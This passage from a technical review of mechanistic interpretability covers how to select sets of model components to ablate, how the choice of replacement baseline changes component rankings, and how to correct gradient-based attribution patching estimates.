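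The argument works for any kind of score, and it also shows when T is the unique best set. Replacing the last component in T with the next one in the ranking gives the second-highest total, so T must be the best set if the kth and (k+1)th scores differ by more than 2e. Without such a gap, removing T may have a nearly optimal effect even if T contains the wrong components. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, find the same pattern in regression problems, where approximate inputs must be much more accurate to identify the right set than to give nearly the right maximum effect.

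In the capped example, the bound is almost uninformative for k = 2. The leave-one-out scores sum to 0 for every pair, but removing A and B has an effect of 0.7, so e is 0.7 and the permitted shortfall of 1.4 is larger than the whole behavior.

Another bound concerns ratios instead of differences. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, study how to choose k items with a high joint value U. They assume that U(∅) = 0, that each item has a positive value alone, that adding an item never lowers U, and that U is submodular, with diminishing returns. The curvature of U compares what an item adds last with what it adds first:

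c = 1 − minᵢ [U(N) − U(N∖{i})] / U({i})

It is 0 if U is additive and 1 if some item adds nothing at the end. For every semivalue, they prove that

U(Tₖ) ≥ (1−c)² · U(R) for every set R of k items

The amount item i adds to any set lies between (1−c)·U({i}) and U({i}), so its score does too. U(Tₖ) is therefore at least 1−c times the total score of Tₖ, and the total score of Tₖ is at least as high as that of R. The total score of R is at least 1−c times the sum of U({i}) over the items in R, and that sum is at least U(R). Combining these inequalities proves that U(Tₖ) ≥ (1−c)²·U(R).

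For someone choosing what to remove, U is the removal effect D. The bound then requires D to be submodular, as it is when components reinforce each other. Substituting D into the definition gives

c = 1 − minᵢ [v({i}) − v(∅)] / LOOᵢ

This compares what each component does when all the others are ablated with the drop from ablating only that component. If every component alone produces at least 80% of its leave-one-out effect, c is at most 0.2 and top-k removal achieves at least 64% of the largest possible drop. A late attention head that needs an earlier head's output would do almost nothing alone, which pushes c toward 1 and the guarantee toward zero. Submodularity also provides a simpler check, because it means no set of k components can have a larger effect than the sum of the k highest leave-one-out scores. Another set can therefore beat Tₖ by at most this sum minus the measured D(Tₖ).

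Redundancy points the other way. If components can replace each other, v is submodular and D is supermodular, so the bound on v concerns which components to keep. The same chain of inequalities, applied to the components that survive, does give a guarantee about removal. Let v(∅) = 0 and let c be the curvature of v. Then

v(N∖Tₖ) ≤ v(N∖R) / (1−c)² for every set R of k components

With c = 0.2, top-k removal leaves at most 1.56 times as much behavior as the best removal of the same size. But if even one component has a complete backup, its leave-one-out score is 0, which makes c equal to 1, and there is no guarantee. This happens in the capped example, even though the top-k set is optimal there. Chi and colleagues consider their bound more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success.

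To test how similarity affects selection, the researchers also made the training examples within each class more alike by averaging their features. The mean accuracy of models trained on sets chosen by Shapley value fell from 0.738 to 0.595. This agrees with the theory, but they did not compute the curvature.

### Testing the conditions on a real model

An editor can estimate how close a network is to additive by ablating random sets of components. Shah and colleagues do this with COAR (component attribution via regression). For each input, COAR zeroes the weights of many random sets of components, one set at a time, and records the output each time. In their image classifiers, the output was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. COAR then fits a linear regression that predicts these outputs from which components were ablated, giving each component a coefficient.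 The researchers then ablate new random sets and correlate the true outputs with the regression's predictions.

The earlier correlations of 0.65 for fitted scores and 0.34 for leave-one-out scores come from this test. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photos, and COAR fitted its scores to 100,000 ablations, each of 5% of the filters. Two methods based on integrated gradients had low correlations. COAR's advantage makes sense because its coefficients average a component's effect over many ablated networks, while a leave-one-out score measures that effect only in the intact network. Still, a correlation of 0.65 means that a linear prediction explains only about 42% of the variation between sets.

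The fraction of components ablated also matters. On a smaller classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues fitted scores to ablations of 10% of the filters. The correlation was 0.74 on new sets of that size, 0.70 when they ablated 12.5%, and 0.68 when they ablated 15%. The decline is mild, but the largest sets were only 50% larger than those used in the fit. Someone who plans to remove twenty components can learn more from scores fitted to ablations of about twenty.

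A poor linear fit doesn't rule out top-k removal, because v may still be an increasing function of a weighted sum. Wang, Yang and colleagues test for this with a small neural network that computes a weighted sum and passes it through an increasing function. They fit the network to sampled sets and divide its squared error on unseen sets by the variance of v. In the capped example, this network could fit perfectly, but a straight line could not. The test can reuse the sets sampled to estimate Shapley values, so it may require no further ablations.

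The researchers tested this on training data, using 200 versions of each dataset with up to half the labels flipped. The lower the error of the fit, the closer the sets with the highest Shapley values came to the best sets found. At high errors, the results varied widely, as one would expect from a condition that is sufficient but not necessary. The researchers also caution that the error is less informative when comparing datasets from different domains. For model components, this suggests using the error to compare behavior measures or ways of dividing up the same network, rather than setting a universal cutoff.

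### Why random sets say little about the top-k set

These tests mostly involve typical sets, but the top-k set is extreme. Tian and colleagues call a measure informative if summed Shapley values predict it to within ε for a random set of a given size, with probability at least 1−δ. The errors on the remaining fraction δ of sets can be any size. There are about 10³⁰ ways to choose eight filters from 22,720, so even if δ is one in a billion, the predictions may be badly wrong for 10²¹ sets, and the top eight may be one of them.

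Backups show how this can happen. When each ablation removes a random 5% of the components, a given pair is removed together in about 250 of 100,000 ablations, and a given trio in about a dozen. Suppose two filters can each do the same job, so removing either one alone has no effect but removing both lowers the output by 1. A regression on such data gives each filter a score of about 0.05, because removing it matters only in the 5% of cases where the other is also gone. The regression therefore predicts that removing both will lower the output by about 0.1 instead of 1. This error hardly affects the correlation on new random sets, because those sets rarely include both filters either.

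Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, found a similar problem with single removals. They study which training examples would change a model's prediction most if they were removed and the model was retrained. The influence function estimates this change from gradients, much as attribution patching estimates a component's effect. In linear regression, the true change equals the estimate divided by 1−hᵢ, where the leverage hᵢ measures how unusual the example's inputs are. The estimate is nearly right for ordinary examples but only half the true change for an example with a leverage of 0.5. The estimates can therefore correlate well with the true changes overall and still miss the most influential example.

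Hu and colleagues also question whether correlation with summed scores is a good way to judge attribution methods, because it may favor methods that also assume additivity. COAR fits its scores to almost exactly this target. Its high correlation is good evidence that it predicts the effects of random ablations, but choosing the best set is a separate problem. Chi and colleagues cite a proof that, for one simple class of submodular functions, no reasonable number of random samples is enough to find a set within any fixed factor of the best.

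A more relevant test would draw its sets from the top of the ranking. If the editor ablates random halves of the top 2k components, any two of them are both removed in about a quarter of the runs, so their interactions affect the results far more. Ablating the top-k set shows whether the prediction was right for that set, but not whether a better set exists among components with low scores.

### Re-scoring, greedy search and exact search

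If the conditions fail, an editor can remove the highest-scoring component, re-score the others in the network that remains, and repeat. When the scores are exact leave-one-out effects, this is greedy search: each step removes the component whose removal lowers the behavior most. With 1,188 components and k = 20, greedy search takes 23,570 ablations, while trying every set would take about 10⁴³. Re-scoring with a gradient estimate needs only about one set of passes per step, but it inherits the estimate's errors.

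Re-scoring works well when components depend on each other. In the network where A needs B and C needs E, removing A makes B useless, so B's new score is 0. The next removal is therefore C or E, which ends the behavior. In cases like this, where D is submodular and never falls as more components are ablated, a classical theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the largest possible drop.

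Greedy search can fail when components are redundant. Suppose A and B can each produce 0.9 of a behavior alone, with no gain from having both, and C adds a separate 0.1. The leave-one-out scores of A and B are 0, so greedy search removes C first. It then removes A or B, which changes nothing, for a total drop of 0.1. Removing A and B would have lowered the behavior by 0.9. The Shapley values of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, so picking the top two finds that pair without re-scoring. The choice of score can therefore matter more than how often one updates it.

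Hu and colleagues describe the same two situations for training examples. They call it amplification when removing several examples together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. If a linear regression contains m copies of an example, each with leverage h, then removing all of them has m(1−h)/(1−mh) times the effect of removing one. For three copies with a leverage of 0.3, the ratio is 21. Under cancellation, removing an example has a positive effect by itself but reduces the total effect once another example is gone.

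Adaptive greedy search refits the model and re-scores the remaining examples after each removal. In a particular linear regression setting with cancellation, it provably finds the best pair to remove, provided that the pair includes the most influential single example. Once that example is removed, the new scores show which of the other removals would now be counterproductive. The search can fail when this condition doesn't hold. Under amplification, the best set may be a cluster of similar examples, none of which is the most influential alone, so the search starts by removing an example outside the cluster and cannot undo that choice.

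In their experiments, adaptive search beat a single ranking at every set size they tried, in average effect and in the share of test cases won. The tasks were a linear regression on the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. This supports re-scoring as a default. But the experiments compared only the two heuristics, so they don't show how close either came to the best set.

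Konrad and Kuschnig can make that comparison because they found an exact method for regressions with a single explanatory variable. Removing a set R of data points changes the slope by W(R)/G(R), where W(R) is the sum of a number wᵢ for each removed point, and G(R) is a total minus the sum of another number cᵢ for each removed point. For a trial value η, the k points with the highest wᵢ + η·cᵢ maximize W(R) − η·G(R). The method then sets η to the ratio W(R)/G(R) for those points and selects again, repeating until the set stops changing. The final set has the largest ratio of any set of size k. The method matched exhaustive search in every simulation small enough to check, and it typically needed three rounds.

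They compared greedy search with these exact answers on seven trials of small loans to poor households. The best sets were often not nested, meaning that the best set of k+1 points did not contain the best set of k. Greedy search can't find every best set in such a sequence because it never removes a point. It often came close to the maximum effect with different points. But in one direction of the trial in Mongolia, after a single change in the best set, its effect stayed well below the maximum for all larger k. A greedy set may be enough for an editor who only wants a large drop, but its members aren't necessarily the components responsible.

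There is no comparable formula for ablating parts of a transformer, so exact search is feasible only on a shortlist. Choosing five components from 20 candidates takes 15,504 ablations, but choosing ten from 100 would take more than 17 trillion. An editor can also try to improve a greedy set by swapping one member for one component outside it whenever this increases D. In the example with A, B and C, swapping C for the missing backup raises the drop from 0.1 to 0.9. With 1,188 components and k = 20, testing every possible swap once takes 23,360 ablations, about as many as the greedy search itself. Swapping can still stall if an improvement requires two swaps at once, as it may when a component has several backups. A shortlist can't include a backup that ranks low on every score used to build it. Models that also include interactions between components can help with the choice, but fitting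 them requires enough ablations in which the relevant components are missing together.

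## Choosing the value that replaces a removed component

All these searches take the set function v as given, but v depends on the baseline, and changing the baseline can change which components rank highest.

### What each baseline removes

Researchers mainly use five baselines.

| Baseline | Replacement value | What the effect measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The loss of the component's whole output | Later layers may never have received a zero there |
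| Dataset mean | The component's average over a reference set of inputs | The importance of its variation between inputs | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Resampling | Its value on another input, drawn at random | The importance of its value belonging to this input | The value may contradict the rest of the network |
| Matched counterfactual | Its value on an input that differs only in the detail under study | Its importance for that detail | The value still carries whatever the two inputs share |
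| Optimal constant | The fixed value that does the least harm | The unavoidable cost of losing its information | The value may bring unused mechanisms into play |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that produces nearly the same output on every prompt can therefore have a large effect under zero ablation but almost none under mean ablation.

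Any of these baselines can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. If a component always outputs 1 or −1, its mean may be 0, which it never outputs. Resampling uses only values that occur, but one head may then carry a name from another prompt while the rest of the network carries the original name. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the neurons in a layer largely determine each other's values, so nearly every ablation creates an unfamiliar combination. How later layers respond to the replacement matters more than whether the combination is unfamiliar.

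The same problem arises with inputs. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) studied networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much blood the heart pumps. Setting the pixels of the left ventricle to zero would create a black patch, which might itself change the network's estimate, so Han and Kim filled the region with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. As a control, they filled an equally large region somewhere else. In one network, replacing the ventricle throughout the video had twice the effect of the control. Replacing it only in the two frames that experts had annotated had no more effect than the control, because the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle.

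### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well a model could perform without any information from a component. They distinguish two ways an ablation hurts performance. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the input look like a different one or by contradicting the information other components carry.

Suppose a classifier must distinguish two equally common inputs and relies entirely on one component to do so. If the component carried no information, the best output would be 50% for each label. If the component takes its value from the other input, the classifier assigns 100% to the wrong label. The second error is much larger, but the extra error comes from the false signal.

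Zero, mean and resample ablation all use a replacement that is independent of the current input, so they all delete everything the component carried about it. They differ only in how much they spoof. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, M(x, a) its output when the component has the fixed value a, and L a measure of the difference between two outputs. Then

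g(a) = the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over inputs x

a* = the value of a that makes g(a) smallest

No other input-independent replacement can have a lower expected loss than a*. Zero and the mean are particular values of a, so neither can have a lower g. Resampling draws a at random, so its expected loss is an average of g(a) over many values, which can't be lower than the minimum. Any excess over g(a*) is therefore due to spoofing. If L is squared distance and the rest of the network responds linearly to the component, in a way unrelated to the component's own value, then a* is the mean. There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

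One study compared ablation methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the name task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of that under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of the loss measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later components misleading information. Optimal ablation also ranked components most similarly to matched counterfactuals, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

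The method has some drawbacks. The best constant for one component depends on which others are removed, so a greedy search would have to optimize new constants for every candidate set. The chosen constants may also activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use. Li and Janson think that models are unlikely to have many such mechanisms for complex tasks, but some exist, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that compensate for missing name movers. And g(a*) is the smallest harm that any constant can cause, which can be far less than the harm from setting the component to zero.

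### How the baseline can reverse a ranking

Suppose a logit difference is the sum of the outputs of two heads, A and B. On a given prompt, A outputs 5 and B outputs 2. Over a reference set, A averages 4.5 and B averages 0.5. On another prompt, A outputs 5 and B outputs −1.

| Baseline | Replacement for A | Replacement for B | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
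| Dataset mean | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The other prompt | 5 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The network is additive, so claims (a) and (b) hold for each baseline and all four families of scores agree. But A ranks first under zero ablation, and B ranks first under the other two baselines. Someone who scored the heads with the mean baseline and then set the top head to zero would choose B and lower the logit difference by 2, while setting A to zero would have lowered it by 5.

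In the last row, A's value equals the baseline, so replacing 5 with 5 changes nothing and the leave-one-out score is 0. Attribution patching and integrated gradients multiply a gradient by the difference between the value and the baseline, so they also return 0, however large the gradient is. A zero score here means only that A has the same value on both prompts.

Mean ablation has a further problem when the editor averages effects over prompts. If the means come from the same prompts that the editor uses to measure the behavior, each head's deviations from its mean cancel out, so every head in an additive network like this one has an average effect of exactly zero. An editor studying harmful answers should therefore take the means from prompts where the behavior is absent.

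### Matching the scores to the removal

The practical rule is to score components with the same baseline that the removal will use. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this on flyvis, a network model of fruit fly motion vision whose wiring follows an anatomical map of the fly's visual system. The model has only 604 connections, each from one cell type to another, so Dhawan could remove every connection individually and measure its true effect. The experiment covered ten trained versions of the model and two behaviors, both involving the direction of motion the model detects in a moving striped pattern.

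Dhawan compared the true effects with scores from integrated gradients and edge attribution patching, which is attribution patching applied to connections. One baseline was zero, and another, the held-out mean, was a connection's average signal over six movies with other directions of motion. The table gives rank correlations, averaged over the models and behaviors.

| Baseline for the scores | Baseline for the removal | Edge attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
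|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Scores that predicted the effects of one kind of removal well were almost useless for predicting the effects of the other. The mismatch mattered less for identifying the most important connections. On average, edge attribution patching ranked about 13 of the 20 most important connections in its top 20 with the matching baseline, and about 10 with a mismatched one. Matching the baseline therefore matters most for predicting the size of an effect, but it also improves the choice of what to remove.

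Matched scores still missed many important connections. Across the ten models and two behaviors, the true top 20s had 400 entries in total. A shortlist of the 40 highest-scoring connections, twice as long as each true top 20, would have missed 127 of these entries (32%) with integrated gradients and 72 (18%) with edge attribution patching. Integrated gradients may have done worse partly because its path changes all 604 connections together, whereas the true effects came from changing one at a time.

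The rule also affects comparisons between methods. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding circuits, includes scores based on counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation, but evaluates all the circuits with counterfactual ablation. If scores based on mean or optimal ablation do poorly, that may be partly because the circuits were evaluated with a different type of ablation.

### Large sets and leaked information

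Dhawan also tested whether the top-ranked connections could sustain the model's behavior alone by keeping the top k, setting the rest to zero, and comparing the output with the full model's on eight short movies. A set passed if the direction and strength of the detected motion were approximately right on at least six movies. The median number of connections needed was 320 when ranked by integrated gradients and all 604 when ranked by edge attribution patching. Ranking by the true single-connection effects also required 320, so better estimates of those effects would not have produced a small circuit. Greedy search found no passing set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models.

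Greedy search seemed to do far better when Dhawan used another baseline, replacing each missing connection with its average signal on the same movie. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of only 4.5 connections. But in 13 of those 16, the chosen connections included no path from the model's light receptors to its output, so they could not have carried any information about the movie.

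A connection's average signal differs from one movie to another, so replacing the signal with its average for the same movie still gives the rest of the network information about which movie is playing. The ablated connections were therefore still supplying part of the answer. Dhawan avoided this leak in the main comparisons by using held-out means, which are averages from other movies.

Leakage can also affect language models. Li and Janson average activations separately at each token position, but only the longest prompts reach the last positions. If a single prompt is the longest, the "average" at its final token is that prompt's own activation. They avoid this by pooling the later positions. Leakage makes D(R) too small because the replacement restores some of what the ablation should have removed.

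### When zero ablation and resampling disagree completely

Yavuz found an extreme disagreement between baselines in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). The small language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the behavior as the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers by the effect of setting them to zero, and measured all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

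The 12 neurons looked responsible for the answers by the usual tests. Setting them all to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of zeroing subsets almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), so claim (a) nearly held within the group. Zeroing neurons chosen on the original questions also lowered the logit difference by 24% on ten new questions.

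Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, which changed the logit difference by no more than about 1%. Replacing the activations with their mean over other questions also had almost no effect. The activations barely varied between questions, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical deviation from the mean of 0.12. Zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about Paris or any other particular answer.

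Both measurements are correct. Permanently zeroing these neurons would weaken the model's answer about Paris, but it would also weaken its answers to the other questions, so the edit would fail claim (d). The random control couldn't reveal this because random neurons don't supply the constant signal.

Yavuz got a different result in a second experiment, which gave three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The models then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz also selected neurons by zero ablation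 for these questions. In Qwen3-1.7B, resampling those neurons from another question did about as much damage as setting them to zero, so their values did depend on the question.

Switching the answer usually required only a few of the 12 copied neurons, and the smallest subset that worked had between one and eight. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the logit difference substantially, so part of the effect was general disruption. The evidence comes only from small models, with at most 11 questions per model and changes only at the last token of the prompt.

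### When zero and mean ablation agree

Zero and mean ablation often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads most important for a set of mathematical word problems from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on them fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked highest for recalling facts whether activations were replaced with zeros, their means or activations from other prompts. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions about their circuits with zero and mean ablation.

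Replacing a component's activation with zero or with a mean should give similar results when the mean is close to zero. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tried both replacements on units that respond to grammar in seven language models. The resulting accuracy losses correlated at 0.99 or more in five models, but at only 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT2-XL. The mean was a single number, averaged over all units in all layers. In the five models with high correlations, it was around 0.0001 or smaller, so the two ablations were nearly identical. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the results are robust to the choice of replacement value than agreement between zero and each unit's own mean would be.

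The results of the random-unit control also depended on the baseline. With zero ablation, removing the chosen units lowered accuracy by 7.6%, compared with an average of 1.7% for random units. With mean ablation, the losses were 7.9% and 5.8%. The chosen units therefore looked far more important than random ones under zero ablation but only slightly more important under mean ablation, so changing the baseline requires rerunning the control.

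Weights usually average close to zero, so deleting them by setting them to zero is similar to replacing them with their average. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared setting damaged weights to zero with setting them to the average of their whole matrix, and found almost no difference in the models' output probabilities. Using row or column averages instead changed the generated text more.

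Other results depend on the baseline. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested the published circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small and found that the circuit reproduced less of the behavior when resampled values, rather than means, replaced the other components. In the same model, Gong and colleagues tested how well single-ablation scores identify backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means. An editor can anticipate such disagreements by comparing a component's mean with its variation between inputs. In Yavuz's capital questions, the neurons' typical size was about 20 times their typical deviation, so zero and mean ablation could be expected to differ.

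### Which baseline to use, and how many

For a permanent deletion, the baseline should be the value that will take the component's place in the edited model. If the editor sets a component's weights to zero, the scores and the final test should use zero ablation, with any remaining bias term included in the baseline. Resampling and counterfactual ablation can't match the finished edit, because they need activations from a second input every time the model runs.

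When zero ablation damages other abilities, it is worth trying a nonzero constant, which the editor can store in the model as a bias. The component's mean output over ordinary prompts keeps the constant signal that later layers may need, and an optimal constant can preserve ordinary behavior even better. The editor should then score the components again with the new constant and check that the unwanted behavior still disappears.

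Testing at least one more baseline helps with diagnosis. If zeroing a set ends the behavior but replacing it with a held-out mean does not, the set probably supplies a general signal, and the editor should look for damage elsewhere. Optimal ablation tests necessity more strictly because it replaces the set with constants chosen to preserve the unwanted behavior as well as possible. If the behavior still disappears, no constants would have preserved it, provided that the optimization found the best ones. *MIB* notes that optimal ablation becomes too slow as models grow, so it is more practical for testing a few candidate sets than for scoring every component.

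Showing that a component causally carries particular information requires a matched counterfactual, which changes that information and little else. Resampling from unrelated inputs is a good control, because an equally large effect would suggest that the replacement disrupts the model more generally. For open-ended behavior such as harmful advice, close matches may be hard to construct, and researchers may have to rely on held-out means and resampling.

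A reasonable minimum for a causal claim is to test three baselines: zero, a held-out mean or resampled value, and a matched counterfactual where one exists. In Dhawan's experiment, the top 20 connections under zero, held-out mean and counterfactual replacement shared an average of only 6.6 members for one behavior and 5.3 for the other. A claim about the shared connections does not depend on which of the three baselines is used, but a claim about any other connection should name the baseline.

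## Correcting scores where gradients mislead

Even when the scores and the removal use the same baseline, a gradient-based estimate of the effect of removing one component can be badly wrong. Researchers accept this risk because gradients take little compute. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP blocks, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Activation patching needs a forward pass for each connection, while attribution patching needs only three passes in total.

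Attribution patching is a first-order Taylor estimate. Let M(a) be the behavior measure as a function of one component's activation a, and let d = a′ − a be the change that a patch would make. Then

M(a + d) = M(a) + ∇M·d + ½ dᵀHd + remainder

Here ∇M is the gradient at a, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as a changes. If we keep only the first two terms, the estimated drop is −∇M·d, which is the earlier formula (a − a′)·∂F/∂a.

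### Saturation

Suppose the behavior depends on a single activation x through f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), and x moves from 1 to a baseline of 0.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True change | f(1) − f(0) | 0.993 |
| Gradient estimate from x = 1 | 1 × 5e⁻⁵ | 0.034 |
| Gradient estimate from x = 0 | 1 × 5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | ∫₀¹ 5e^(−5α) dα | 0.993 |
| Integrated gradients with five points | average slope at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | 0.578 |

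The curve has almost flattened out, or saturated, by x = 1, so the gradient there misses 97% of the effect. Integrated gradients recover the whole change because the integral of a slope is the total rise. In practice, researchers approximate the integral using gradients at a few points. The five points in the table follow the EAP-IG formula and miss the steep start of the curve. Using the midpoints of the same five intervals would give 0.953.

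Attention in transformers often saturates. A head compares a query vector with a key vector for each token, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that sum to 1. When one token's weight is close to 1, a small change to its key barely affects the weights, but replacing the key may shift the head's attention to other tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low in Pythia-12B were queries and keys affected by this saturation. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for every replaced query and key and uses the gradient only to estimate the effect of the new weights. This takes less computation than two more forward passes, but it assumes that the rest of the network responds roughly linearly.

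EAP-IG instead averages gradients over blends of the two prompts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared it with plain edge attribution patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated with true patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, always higher than the plain scores. But its total error was not consistently lower, and it ranked connections more accurately only among the top 50 or so. It still tended to find better circuits. On subject–verb agreement, the circuits from plain gradients failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. According to *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses EAP-IG to decide where to edit factual knowledge, circuits from plain gradients often lack key intermediate components. This family of methods is still a standard point of comparison, and *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it to benchmark a new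 method that needs no second prompt.

EAP-IG moves all activations together, so its scores match the effects of single components only if the components do not interact. Integrating along a path that moves one head while the others stay fixed gives that head's exact effect with enough steps, but it requires separate passes for every head.

### Cancellation

A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose a head raises a logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 indirectly, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

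AtP* addresses this with a step called GradDrop. It runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. This assumes that blocking a single layer is enough to separate the opposing effects. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a high score doesn't show whether a component supports the behavior or suppresses it. GradDrop also helps less with scores averaged over many prompts, because the effects tend to cancel only on particular prompts.

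Kramár and colleagues then patch the highest-ranked components exactly, which reveals any that scored too high. Components that scored too low are harder to find. To put an upper bound on how large their effects could be, the researchers patch random sets of the remaining components and compare the results with and without each component. This bound assumes that effects roughly add up, so it could miss two backups that seldom appear in the same random set.

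### Attention that shifts to a substitute

A gradient near zero is sometimes accurate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that gives three tokens attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The tokens have values 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Suppressing the attention score of either of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing both moves all the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

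The gradient of the output z with respect to attention score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where sⱼ is the attention weight of token j and gⱼ is the gradient of z with respect to that weight. For the first two tokens, g is the same and the third weight is zero, so the gradient vanishes. It is correct, because neither score has any effect alone. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

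Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), estimates the effect of changing several attention scores together. During the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. If the third token's weight were 0.01 instead of 0, a temperature of 2 would raise it to about 0.07, and the gradients for the first two scores would become several times larger.

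GIM makes two other changes. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, so removing one component amplifies the rest. GIM keeps this scale factor fixed. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same component. For example, if a query is 4x and a key is 5x, changing x from 3 to 0 lowers their product by 180, but the gradient estimate of the drop is 360. Halving corrects this estimate, but it would wrongly halve the score of a component that affects only the query. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this correction is coarse. They also call it naive to assume, as GIM does, that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores.

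### Replacing slopes with ratios

*RelP* (relevance patching; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers and other networks. Many activation functions multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. RelP treats this factor as constant, along with the attention weights and the normalization's scale factor.

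RelP in effect treats the output of each nonlinear step as proportional to its input. On the curve above, it replaces the slope of 0.034 at x = 1 with the ratio f(1)/1 = 0.993, which gives exactly the right score for a baseline of 0. For a baseline of 0.5, the true change is only 0.075, but the rule gives 0.5 × 0.993 = 0.497, overstating the change by a factor of about 6.6. The gradient estimate of 0.017 understates it by a factor of about 4.5.

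On the name task, RelP's scores for the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP and attribution patching each take three passes. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. RelP holds attention weights constant, so its scores leave out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends.

### Measuring the error of the estimate

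These remedies each target a particular part of the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error itself. By the Taylor formula, the true change minus the first-order estimate is

error = ½ dᵀHd + remainder

The remainder is at most L‖d‖³/6, where L bounds how fast the Hessian changes between a and a′. The quadratic term therefore dominates for small changes.

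The curvature of the component's own activation function, its local curvature, is a poor basis for estimating this term. H describes how the behavior measure responds to the activation, and that response depends on all the later layers. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that this network curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the scores with local curvature left errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

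Computing dᵀHd doesn't require the full matrix H. One takes the gradient, multiplies it by d, and differentiates the result again to get the vector Hd, called a Hessian-vector product. The corrected estimate is then

∇M·d + ½ dᵀHd

If d is large, a single correction can overestimate or underestimate the effect. The multi-step version divides d into K equal steps and applies the correction at each step, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². In the example with f(x), one step gives an estimated effect of 0.118, five steps give 0.867, and ten give 0.957, compared with the true effect of 0.993.

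Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score:

R = |dᵀHd| / (2·|∇M·d|)

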